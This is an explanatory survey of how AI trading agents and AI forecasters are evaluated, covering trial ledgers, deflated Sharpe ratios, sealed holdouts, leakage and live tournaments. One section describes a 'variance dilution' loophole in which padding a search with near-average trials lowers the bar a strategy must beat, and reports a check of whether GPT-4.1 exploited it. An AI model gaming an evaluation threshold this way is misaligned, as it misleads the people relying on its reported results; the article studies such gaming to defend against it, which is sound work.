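An AI agent can write and score a hundred trading strategies before anyone looks at the results. The methods used in finance to correct for such a search require a complete list of trials, which the agent's software can keep automatically. Several studies from 2026 kept such a list and then tested the winning strategies on later prices. Most of them failed, although many of the test periods were too short to detect modest skill.

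### Recording every trial

The fullest example is *What survives honest evaluation?* by Eray Gençay, an independent researcher. The paper describes a system in which a language model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4.1, builds each trading strategy from a fixed set of price and volume measures, rules for combining them, and ways of turning the result into a portfolio. The model can't write its own code. A single program scores every strategy and records it in a trial ledger, and the agent has no other way to get a score.

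The agent works on a design period, 2017 to 2021, and never sees results from the evaluation period, 2022 to 2025. It trades the 200 most heavily traded shares from a list of 453 large US companies, and the program charges it for commissions, spreads, borrowing and the effect of its own orders on prices. Gençay ran six experiments:

| Experiment | Strategies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A planted strategy that knows tomorrow's returns | Passed |
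| 2 | Textbook strategies, such as buying recent winners | None came close |
| 3 | About 100 strategies written by the agent | The best fell short |
| 4 | Repeats with other costs, other sets of shares and new searches | Nothing active passed |
| 5 | Agent, textbook and passive strategies on 39 exchange-traded funds | Only the passive ones passed |
| 6 | Human trading rules fixed before the test | Failed on later data |

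The two tests for a strategy are whether its deflated Sharpe ratio in the design period is at least 0.95 and whether the 95% confidence interval for its Sharpe ratio in the evaluation period lies entirely above zero.

### The best of 102 trials

The third experiment's ledger listed 102 trials, including a few comparison strategies. The winning strategy bet against recent price moves, took trading volume into account and changed its holdings monthly. Its annual Sharpe ratio in the design period was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares in equal amounts.

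The luck threshold was 1.21. Since K is about 2.54 for 102 trials, the trials' Sharpe ratios must have had a standard deviation of about 0.48, close to the 0.45 that chance alone would produce in five years of data. The winner beat the threshold by 0.48, or about 1.07 standard errors, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86.

The winner had a Sharpe ratio of 0.18 on the later data. It gained 4.7% over four years, while holding all the shares gained 40.8%. The confidence interval for the Sharpe ratio, from −0.80 to 1.14, excludes values near the original 1.69 but is consistent with a modest real advantage.

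The result in the design period also depended on how Gençay counted trials. The 100 proposals used only 22 different combinations of measures. Counting 22 trials, with the same spread, raises the deflated Sharpe ratio to about 0.96, which would pass. Gençay made the cautious choice to count every trial, and the later data gave no reason to change it.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 searched 39 combinations but found nothing better. Its best strategy scored 0.44 in the design period and −0.33 afterwards.

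In five shorter searches of 18 trials each, GPT-4.1 kept producing the same family of strategies, which trade when prices start to move unusually far. The winning strategy from each search made money on later data, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.60 for holding all the shares over the same four years. Their deflated Sharpe ratios were only 0.15 to 0.29. Three of the five strategies were almost identical, so they don't amount to five separate confirmations.

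### What the statistics could not catch

The planted strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 in the design period and 51.5 in the evaluation period. Its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00, because no realistic number of trials would produce a ratio of 34.7 by luck. It also passed the test for the probability of backtest overfitting (PBO). Later data didn't reveal the flaw either, because the strategy still used the next day's returns.

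A Sharpe ratio of 35 would make any trader suspicious. A smaller leak that raised the ratio from 0.5 to 1.5 would be harder to notice, and deflation can't distinguish it from skill. Gençay therefore doesn't let the agent use any measure that contains future information. This can't stop a language model from remembering which kinds of strategy did well in past years, but such memories should have helped the agent, so they don't explain why it failed.

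PBO had a different limitation, which is that it only checks whether a winner stays above the median trial. In the main search it was only 0.01, which usually counts as a very good result. But most of the agent's strategies were losing money, so a strategy could stay above the median without being much good. Gençay explains that the winner kept its rank on later data while losing its absolute advantage. PBO also uses only the design period, so it cannot detect that a strategy worked throughout 2017 to 2021 and then stopped working.

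PBO was more useful on the exchange-traded funds. It was 0.80 for a set of 20 trials, and the Sharpe ratio of the agent's best strategy then fell from 0.37 to −0.23.

### A lower bar for a strategy named in advance

With one trial, the luck threshold is zero, so a researcher who writes down a single strategy before looking at the data needs much less evidence than an agent that tries a hundred. In Gençay's figures, holding all the shares had a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.99 in the design period when treated as a strategy chosen in advance, but 0.45 when the same returns had to beat the threshold for the 102-trial search.

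The lower bar is fair only if the strategy really is the first attempt. Gençay entered a trading system that was already in use and counted it as one trial. That count leaves out any adjustments made to the system before the study, which an outsider can't reconstruct. On gold, the system made 34% between 2007 and 2016, then lost 13% between 2017 and 2025, while gold gained 257%.

Other researchers make the promise easier to check by restricting access to the final data. *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system whose ledger links each entry to the previous one, so deleting a failure breaks the chain. The system rejects near-copies of earlier ideas and opens the final period only once per campaign, after writing a permanent receipt. If the program crashes once the receipt is written, the researcher doesn't get another try.

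One of its language-model searches produced a rule for selling insurance against a same-day fall in large US technology shares, on Mondays and Tuesdays only. The rule passed every test in two successive periods before failing in the third:

| | Discovery | Validation | Final period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 2.94 | 3.34 | 0.26 |
| Trades | 221 | 43 | 72 |

The validation and final periods each lasted only about six months, so the fall in the ratio from 3.34 to 0.26 could be mostly noise. The fall is still a good reason not to trade the rule, and a team that had stopped after validation could have reported a ratio above 3.

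A separate campaign shows why a second period matters even when the tests are strict. Zhang tried 232 simple rules on funds, and four passed the first period. Some of the four bought after a 20-day rise and others after a 20-day fall, so the condition was useless. The rules were profitable because prices rose through most of the period. Three of the four went on to validation, and all three failed. Zhang reports that two findings from other campaigns did pass tests set in advance. One was a link between low later returns and the share of a company's trading that happens away from public exchanges.

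*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* used a similarly sealed test for models that read company news, and the researchers opened it only once. The main model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.065 with the day's share-price moves in the last validation quarter. In the sealed test, the correlation was 0.020, and the researchers couldn't rule out a true correlation of zero. Filters that had produced Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 on the validation data also failed in the sealed test.

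Some of the models understood the news. The forecasts of three commercial models had correlations of 0.074 to 0.077 with the price change from the previous close to the next morning's open, but about zero with the change after that. The price had already moved by the time a trader could act, so the models' skill might earn them a good score in a forecasting tournament but would not make money in trading.

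### When the threshold becomes part of the search

In the studies so far, the researcher applied the correction after the agent had finished. Gençay (2026), in *Can a search hold its own bar?*, applied it during the search. After each trial, the software recalculates the luck threshold, or bar, from the current ledger. The agent can keep a new strategy only if that strategy beats both the bar and the best strategy yet. If nothing beats the final bar, the search reports "no certifiable discovery".

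This creates a loophole. The bar is √V × K(N), where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios of the N trials so far. Suppose the agent adds a mediocre trial whose ratio exactly equals the average:

- The sum of squared deviations stays the same, but the variance now divides it by N instead of N − 1. This lowers √V by a fraction of about 1/(2N).
- K(N) grows roughly as √(2 ln N), so one more trial raises it by a fraction of about 1/(2N ln N).

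The bar therefore changes by a fraction of about

−(1/2N) × (1 − 1/ln N)

which is negative once there are three or more trials. Gençay calls this variance dilution. For example, 50 trials whose ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5 give a bar of 1.14. Thirty more trials at the average reduce √V by 21% and raise K by 8%, so the bar falls to 0.97. A strategy with a ratio of 1.05 would now pass, although nothing about it has changed.

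Anyone who calculates a deflated Sharpe ratio after a search can exploit the same loophole by adding unremarkable trials to the record. Replacing N with an effective number of trials would make the problem worse, because near-copies would then reduce both the trial count and the variance of Sharpe ratios across trials.

Gençay tried two defences. The first sets a minimum for the variance, based on earlier searches, and the second never lets the bar fall. Gençay tested them by replaying 12 recorded searches with 30 near-average trials inserted into each. The ordinary bar fell by a median of 0.18. With the minimum variance it fell by 0.05, and with the second defence it didn't fall at all. But a bar that can only rise discourages bold ideas, because a very bad result increases the variance and permanently raises the bar for the strategy the agent already holds.

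The agents showed little sign of exploiting the loophole themselves. When GPT-4.1 could see the ordinary bar, 69% of its trials were near-copies of earlier ones, compared with 65% when it couldn't. Each condition had only three searches, so this difference means very little.

### Thirty-six searches that reported nothing

Gençay ran 53 searches for trading strategies, most of them with about 100 trials. In 37 searches, a strategy had to beat a threshold to count as a discovery, and 36 of those ended without one. The other 16 had no threshold, and all of them ended with a strategy being reported. On later data, the confidence interval for the selected strategy included zero in all 53 searches. The one strategy that beat the threshold had a Sharpe ratio of 0.58 on later data, with an interval from −0.29 to 1.54.

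The bar changed what the system reported to its user at the end, but it did not help the agents find better strategies. The change is still useful if the system would otherwise have confidently reported a worthless strategy. The bar could also be used to stop the search early, once it had stayed at or above the best score for three trials in a row. The search then ended after eight or nine trials and cost about $0.10 instead of $1.80.

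But the bar was stricter than its formula suggests. A search through 100 independent, worthless strategies should beat it more than four times in ten, but only one of the 37 searches did. One likely reason is that the trials were too similar. The returns from 100 trials varied only as much as those of six to eight independent strategies by one measure, and 10 to 32 by another. Using the effective number of strategies in the formula instead of 100 would have lowered the bar by 0.19 to 0.36. Trading costs are another likely reason, because they push the average strategy below zero, while the formula assumes an average of zero.

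### Published agents and a larger search

Most developers of trading agents haven't published a record of every attempt, so readers can't correct the scores for the number of attempts. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead tested two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, on more shares and over longer periods than their original evaluations, which had covered six months and five or six companies.

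Even on the original dates, some results were hard to reproduce. FinMem's developers had reported a Sharpe ratio of 2.68 on Tesla shares. Li and colleagues got 0.93 with one language model and 0.40 with another. The reported figure was weak evidence anyway, because over six months it is less than two standard errors above zero. The longer tests, which covered up to 20 years, gave these Sharpe ratios:

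| Shares | Buy and hold | FinMem | FinAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Netflix | 0.62 | 0.29 | −0.51 |
| Random groups of five | 0.32 | −0.25 | 0.09 |
| Shares with strong recent returns | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Tesla is the only share in the table on which FinMem kept up with holding the shares, and it is also the one on which FinMem's original result was best. Li and colleagues found that the agents were too cautious in rising markets and took too much risk in falling ones. The comparison can't show how much of the original advantage came from trying many versions and how much from choosing favourable companies and dates.

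The search in *VST* had a more encouraging result. Its agents built 852 portfolios of Chinese shares, for which the luck threshold was a Sharpe ratio of about 1.36. The 20 best all beat it, with development ratios between 1.50 and 1.98. In a later period that no agent had seen, their median ratio was 0.71, compared with −0.23 for all 852. Choosing portfolios by development score therefore gave better results than average, but the median ratio of the top 20 fell by at least half.

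The ranking was too rough to identify the best portfolio. The portfolio with the highest development score scored only 0.25 on the later data, and the rank correlation between the two periods was 0.19. All these figures exclude trading costs, which could remove much of the 0.71.

### Whether the tests reject too much

A test may reject nearly every strategy because the strategies are worthless or because it cannot detect a good one. Its ability to detect a good one depends mostly on the length of the record. On average, a strategy's t-statistic (its measured Sharpe ratio in standard errors) is its true annual ratio times the square root of the number of years. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 therefore needs about eleven years of later data to reach a t-statistic of 2, as *What survives honest evaluation?* calculates. Even then, it has only about an even chance of passing. It would need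 about 22 years for an 80% chance.

Four years of later data are far too little to judge a strategy. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 had a ratio of 0.67 between 2022 and 2025, which is only 1.3 standard errors above zero. The agents' strategies failed to pass in those years, but that alone is weak evidence against them. The main search provides stronger evidence, because its winner did much worse than simply holding the shares.

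The design-period test was also demanding. To reach a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95 against a threshold of 1.21, a strategy needed a measured Sharpe ratio of about 1.95 over five years. A strategy with a true ratio of 1, which most investors would be happy with, would measure that high only about 2% of the time.

The S&P 500 fund and an equal holding of all 39 exchange-traded funds both passed the tests on nine years of later data, from 2017 to 2025. The S&P 500 fund had a ratio of 0.85, with an interval from 0.24 to 1.53. A well-known trend-following strategy gained 55% but failed, with a ratio of 0.49. A portfolio with random weights gained 23%, so a profit on later data is not enough to show skill.

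The passive funds passed, which shows that the tests can accept a strategy. But nobody had picked those funds from a hundred trials, so their passing doesn't show whether a good strategy found by an agent would also pass. Gençay acknowledges that the later study never planted a strategy with a real advantage to measure how often such a strategy would be rejected.

Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, did plant some. Each simulated search had 40 strategies, five of them truly profitable, and 322 days of data for choosing among them. Zheng compared picking the highest Sharpe ratio with a set of four tests that included the deflated Sharpe ratio:

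| True annual Sharpe ratio of the good strategies | False picks without the tests | Searches in which a strategy passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 59% | 1.7% |
| 1.3 | 24% | 4.7% |
| 2.5 | 1% | 60% |
| 5.1 | 0% | 100% |

No false strategies passed the tests except in the first row, where they made up 40% of the few that passed. The tests therefore gave the most protection where they also rejected nearly every good strategy. When the good strategies were strong enough to pass often, simply picking the best one rarely meant choosing a false one. Zheng concludes that such tests make sense when adopting a false strategy costs more than missing a real one.

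Zheng also found that the tests can fail unnoticed. In simulations based on real Chinese funds, the first version of the tests rejected every strategy, including planted ones with a t-statistic of 4. That version used each strategy's total return, which moved mostly with the market because the market's daily swings were three times as large as the strategy's own. After Zheng subtracted the market's return, the tests found a good strategy in 98% of searches with planted strategies of that strength. A team whose tests reject every strategy should plant a known good one before blaming the agent.

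Newer agents have also done better. In *Report2Alpha-Bench*, Zhang, Yang and Meng (2026) gave each of four models research reports from Chinese brokers and seven rounds to develop signals for ranking shares, using data from 2022 and 2023. A fixed rule then combined the best signals that differed enough from one another, and the researchers tested each combination on data from 2024 and 2025. A combination passed if its Sharpe ratio was at least 2, excluding returns due to the market, industries and common investment styles. Of the 28 combinations, 19 passed, compared with 12 when the rule could use only first-round signals.

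A worthless combination would pass less than 1% of the time, so luck can't explain 19 passes. The training scores didn't reveal which models would do best, though. The middle columns give the average Sharpe ratio of the 20 signals that scored highest in training:

| Model | Training data | Later data | Combinations that passed, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.93 | 3.24 | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 3.83 | 2.78 | 5 |
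| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.73 | 2.29 | 4 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 3.67 | 2.03 | 3 |

The two GPT models proposed more varied signals in each round, and runs with more variety tended to score higher on later data. This fits the earlier searches, in which 100 trials contained few separate ideas. The agents in this study also had 1,454 kinds of data, including minute-by-minute trading, while GPT-4.1 had chosen from daily prices and volumes.

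The scores ignore trading costs, which can be high for signals that change every day. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the models' training data may have described how similar signals performed in 2024 and 2025. If so, some of the 19 passes came from leakage, and counting the trials would not have revealed it.

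## AI forecasters on past questions and on live ones

FutureSearch develops its forecaster mostly on resolved questions and then enters it in public tournaments, so it has results on both past and live questions. The two sets of results involve different questions, competitors and scoring rules, so the gap between them doesn't measure selection inflation. They do show how much of a tuned forecaster's lead could be luck.

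### A frozen web

In July 2026, FutureSearch's benchmark, Bench to the Future 3 (BTF-3), had 1,907 resolved questions, 1,515 yes-or-no and 392 numerical. FutureSearch had saved tens of thousands of web pages for each question before it resolved. When the forecaster runs a search, a program sends the query to Google, discards every result that has no saved copy, and writes new summaries from the saved text. Google still ranks the results, and El Lahib and colleagues note that this ranking reflects what is relevant today.

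The forecaster reads dozens of pages per question, which costs about $1 per question with a leading model, or about $2,000 for the whole benchmark. Each new version answers the same questions from the same saved pages. To compare two versions, FutureSearch averages the differences between their scores on each question, then estimates the margin of error by resampling the questions many times and recalculating the average.

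In one test, FutureSearch ran the same model in two scaffolds. Their scores on individual questions had a correlation of 0.91, so comparing the scores question by question cancelled out most of the luck. Without this pairing, a single system's Brier score on BTF-3 has a margin of error of about ±0.007, enough to hide most of the differences between leading systems.

### A lead of 0.010

FutureSearch's system led the strongest single-model agent in its July table, Claude Opus 4.8, by 0.010, with a margin of error of ±0.003. That margin assumes the questions are independent. If they came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, it would be about ±0.005, still well below the lead. The system combines several agents' forecasts, and part of its lead may come from this averaging. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the leaderboard, leaves the system out for that reason.

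The best of 1,000 equally good versions should gain only about 0.003 by luck on 1,900 independent questions, so picking the luckiest version from a fixed list can't explain a lead of 0.010. Combining every change that seemed to help can inflate the score much more. If ten useless instructions can appear to gain 0.004, as in the earlier Osprey example, 25 useless changes would appear to gain the full 0.010. Testing them would cost $50,000 at $2,000 a run.

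FutureSearch's live results make it very unlikely that its changes were useless, but the company acknowledges the risk of overfitting, writing that "a benchmark a team iterates against is a benchmark that team can overfit". It relies on tournaments as the final test. Neither its article nor its results page gives the number of versions it has scored on BTF-3.

Breaking down the results creates more chances to be misled. FutureSearch replaced its own scaffold with the model developers' scaffolds. GPT-5.5 improved by 0.009 (p < 0.001). Opus 4.8 did not change significantly at one setting and got worse by 0.007 at another (p = 0.04). FutureSearch traced that loss to questions asked 60 days ahead (p = 0.03). The GPT-5.5 improvement would remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the Opus losses might not.

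By November 2026, BTF-3 had grown to 2,386 questions and the system's lead over the best single model had halved to 0.005, according to a FutureSearch results page (2026). The smaller lead isn't a sign of overfitting, because the comparison now included a stronger model, Claude Opus 5. The system's lead over Opus 4.8 had grown to 0.016, but by then FutureSearch's system was also using Opus 5.

FutureSearch could run a better check by comparing the July version of the system, unchanged, with Opus 4.8 on the roughly 600 questions in the August batch. If the July lead was partly selection inflation, it should shrink, and 600 independent questions would be enough to measure it to within about ±0.005. All the BTF-3 questions start from late April or May 2026, so changes in the world between batches would hardly affect the comparison. For the same reason, the check could not show whether some of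 the lead came from the system suiting that particular period.

### From past rankings to tournaments

Wildman and colleagues found, in their paper on the first edition, that pastcasting could produce results "comparable" to those from live questions. FutureSearch describes the finding as showing that rankings on past questions track rankings on live ones. This supports using past questions to compare language models, which often differ widely in skill. But versions of a single forecaster differ much less, and the finding doesn't show that past questions can reliably rank them after a long search.

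In July FutureSearch's bot was first of 163 in the summer round of FutureEval, Metaculus's tournament for bots. By November it was second of 284, with 5,784 points to the leader's 5,803. It also enters MiniBench, a shorter Metaculus contest that starts every two weeks. In the 11 scored rounds that started between June and October 2026, the bot won three times and always finished in the top 6%. Luck can't explain that record. But nine bots won at least one round, so a single first place is weak evidence of which bot is best.

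Some bot makers tune their bots on MiniBench itself. This is much safer than reusing past questions, because every round has new questions and a version that was lucky in one round is tested again in the next.

These placings show that FutureSearch's forecaster is skilful compared with other bots, but not whether its true lead over Opus 4.8 is 0.010 or 0.006, because the tournaments use different questions and score each bot against a changing set of rivals.

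### A tuned prompt that lost

Metaculus has come closer to a direct test. The best GPT-4.1 prompt from Wilson's optimizer had beaten the starting prompt on separate questions, and Metaculus then entered both in the autumn 2025 tournament. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that, over about 350 questions, the optimized prompt averaged 2.76 points per question and the starting prompt averaged 4.71.

The loss may have occurred because Wilson had scored prompts by how closely they matched the human crowd's forecasts, while the tournament scored them on actual outcomes. A prompt can get better at imitating the crowd without getting better at forecasting. The loss may also have been chance. Selection inflation probably wasn't the main cause, since the separate questions had already confirmed the improvement. In spring 2026, a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimized prompt came seventh of Metaculus's 65 in-house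 bots.

The same synthesis finds that bot makers who don't backtest have stayed competitive with those who do. In a survey of bot makers in autumn 2025, development time had almost no correlation with scores. The synthesis recommends research on how much backtesting improves live results, which is the comparison needed here.

### Forecasters trained on resolved questions

Some developers use resolved questions to train the language model itself. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many forecasts, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of reasoning that scored well. The developers then choose among training runs and settings, so selection inflation can occur here too.

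The table lists several published forecasters and OracleProto (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing existing models. Halawi and colleagues' 2024 system is mainly of historical interest.

| System | Learned from | Test on past questions | Live test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halawi and colleagues | Questions that resolved before June 2023 | 914 questions that opened from June 2023 onwards | None |
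| OpenForecaster | Questions that a model wrote from news articles | News questions from May to August 2025 | Unknown as of May 2026 |
| Mantic's trained model | Resolved questions | Metaculus questions from the second quarter of 2025: score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 | Mantic has done well in tournaments, possibly with other models |
| Foresight-32B | Resolved questions | Metaculus questions: Brier score of 0.179, against 0.211 for a larger untrained model | First in the sports section of Prophet Arena |
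| BRANCHUS | Outcomes of questions that a program wrote from daily news | Main tests used unresolved questions | First on FutureX for three weeks |
| OracleProto, 27 model configurations | Nothing, since it tests existing models | 300 questions that resolved between 12 March and 21 September 2026 | None |

*Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BRANCHUS. Each day, a program reads 125 news sites and writes questions that resolve the next day. BRANCHUS answers them, and the outcomes become training data. This avoids most of the delay in live testing, but only for events a day away.

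Chen and colleagues compared BRANCHUS with rival scaffolds on four language models. It had the best overall rating on all four, but its lead over the closest rival ranged from 0.5 to 10.7 points. On FutureX, a public benchmark with new questions every week, it ranked first three weeks in a row. FutureX calculates ratings over a sliding window of several weeks, so one good week can raise several ratings, and the three first places are weaker evidence than three independent wins would be.

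Ma and colleagues list all 27 configurations they tested. The equivalent for developers who tune a forecaster would be a count of every prompt, training run and setting they scored. Suppose a new forecaster beats its predecessor by 0.008 on 300 independent past questions. If it was the only version tested, luck would produce a lead that large less than 2% of the time. If it was the best of 1,000 versions that were all only as good as the predecessor, the expected lead would be about 0.009, so the result would be no evidence of improvement. Readers who don't know how many versions were tested can't tell these cases apart, but the lack of a count doesn't show that the score is inflated.

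*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 12 benchmark papers that found substantial gaps in reporting. Some of the papers didn't describe the scaffold, and without it nobody else can run the same system on new questions.

Early claims that AI had caught up with human forecasters show that a score on past questions can be weak evidence. In 2024 Long Phan and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd. That difference is much smaller than the chance variation on 177 questions, and the model did not keep its lead when Halawi informally tried another set. The model also beat the crowd only after the researchers rescaled its probabilities, and they did not rescale the crowd's.

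The AIA Forecaster, a system from 2025, scored 0.108 on past questions and 0.100 on 64 live ones, where lower is better. The past score could still be inflated, because the live questions may have been easier.

### Designs that limit the problem

*FutureSim* replays news from January to March 2026 and resolves questions along the way, so an agent can learn from its early mistakes without seeing later events. The best agent answered only 25% of the questions correctly, and many were worse calibrated than a forecaster that always gives the same probability. With that much room for improvement, a real advance should be easy to tell from luck. But a developer can replay the same three months repeatedly, and what they learn from one run carries over to the next.

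Hindcast, by Ye and colleagues, replays questions from the prediction market Polymarket and compares each forecast with the market price at the same moment, which accounts for some periods being easier to forecast than others. If a researcher tested 50 prompts this way and picked the best, its lead over the market would still be inflated.

OracleProto makes old questions reusable. It cuts off search the day before a question resolves and lets a model answer only if the model's training data end before that cutoff. A second model then reads every search result and removes those that contain later information. Ma and colleagues tested four models with and without this filter. Removing the filter raised their scores by 13 to 16 points out of 100, more than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of the 27 configurations. The filter also removed some legitimate pages, so the increase doesn't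 measure leakage alone.

OracleProto controls leakage well. After filtering, 1.37% of a sample of 10,000 search results still contained later information. But it is designed to let people use the same 300 questions repeatedly, which makes adaptive reuse more likely. With so many configurations, the top one would also be expected to score about two points above average even if all were equally good.

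The best protection against reuse is a supply of new questions. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) describes a program that finds events, writes questions and records outcomes for any past date. A team could tune its forecaster on one batch and generate another for the final test. The first release has 287 questions, 54 of them linked to Polymarket. On those 54, the best three of eight agents scored slightly better than the market, which could easily happen by chance if all eight were only as good as the market.

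### The cancer-trial audit

An AI forecaster can score much lower on later outcomes than on past ones even when nobody has tuned anything. Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, asked four language models whether late-stage cancer trials would finish or stop early. Fezzi used fixed prompts and released every reply, so nobody searched for the best-scoring version.

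The measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen completed trial than to a randomly chosen stopped one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On 675 past trials, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.923.

Part of that came from a leak in the trial records. The registry replaces the planned number of patients with the number who enrolled, which is usually far lower if the trial stopped early. Dividing actual by planned enrolment gave an AUC of 0.755 without any language model. The planned number alone gave 0.455, no better than guessing.

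| Model | 675 past trials, all details | Same trials, enrolment removed | 136 trials with later outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.923 | 0.899 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.874 | 0.844 | 0.647 |

Removing the enrolment figure made little difference to the language models, probably because they already knew many of the trials. The four models gave the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials when shown only the design, with no title.

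The 136 later trials reached their final status after GPT-5.5's training data ended in December 2025. Claude's training data run to June 2026, so it could have seen some of the outcomes. Only 43 trials finished after every published cutoff. If Claude's advantage came from memory, it should have been largest on trials whose outcomes only Claude could have seen. Its lead over GPT-5.5 was 0.01 on those trials and 0.24 on trials whose outcomes neither model could have seen. That suggests real skill, but the 0.24 lead is very uncertain because only nine of the 43 trials stopped early.

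The drop from 0.899 to 0.722 isn't a clean measure of memory either, because all the past trials had published results and many of the later ones did not. But it happened with almost no selection, even though anyone who saw a drop this large in a heavily tuned forecaster might well have blamed selection.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus avoids much of the problem when comparing bots with people by choosing the bots on one set of questions and testing them on another. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, in early 2026 it ranked 173 bots on 198 questions and combined the forecasts of the ten best into a team. It then compared the team with ten professional forecasters on 99 other questions.

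For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. A score of zero is a tie, and −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
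| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which reports a p-value of 0.935. That implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so the true difference could be several points in favor of either team. Scored individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

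A team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 in the summer, far below the top ten. Choosing bots by their record therefore selected for real skill.

The results show that the best bots can forecast events whose outcomes nobody knows yet about as well as a team of experts. The comparison doesn't include the bots' scores on past questions, so it can't show how inflated those scores were. A bot whose past score exaggerates its accuracy by 0.01 could still do very well on live questions. Newer language models also explain part of the improvement since 2025, whatever testing methods the bot makers used.

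### When hundreds of bots enter

In a live tournament, a team's luck on old questions no longer counts, but with hundreds of entrants, the top scores still partly reflect luck on the new ones. In the spring, the ten best bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points per question, each with a margin of about ±4, so ten equally good bots could easily have scores that far apart. If the best 20 were equally skilled, the winner should score about four points too high by luck, or about a fifth of the winning average.

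ForecastBench, a live benchmark with hundreds of entries, has the same difficulty. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. A system from the company Cassi AI was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute warned that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and that the comparison relied on a statistical adjustment for differences in the questions.

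*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compared 527 entries with the market price instead. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for 527 tests. Dominus describes the benchmark as the price that entrants were shown, but the scores use the price ten days later, which was more accurate by about 0.008, so the comparison is a little harsh on the entries. Even so, three quarters of the entries on the public leaderboard scored no better than copying the older price would have.

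Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with Brier scores better than the market's by 0.022 and 0.017 (p = 0.004 and 0.017 before any correction). Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were always the benchmark's human reference point, but less convincing for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled it out for its high rank on largely the same questions. A fair test would use only questions that resolved after the July announcement.

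FutureSearch's best-ranked bot was 19th of 506 on ForecastBench in November, but reporting only the best bot's rank may introduce some selection too.

Profits in prediction markets raise the same question on a larger scale. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander believes a founder who told him that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi. If every bet had been fair, at most about one trader in 57,000 would have multiplied their money that many times, so this result would be very strong evidence of skill for a trader chosen in advance. It is weaker evidence here because Alexander met the founder at a prediction market conference, where traders who lost their money are less likely to mention it.
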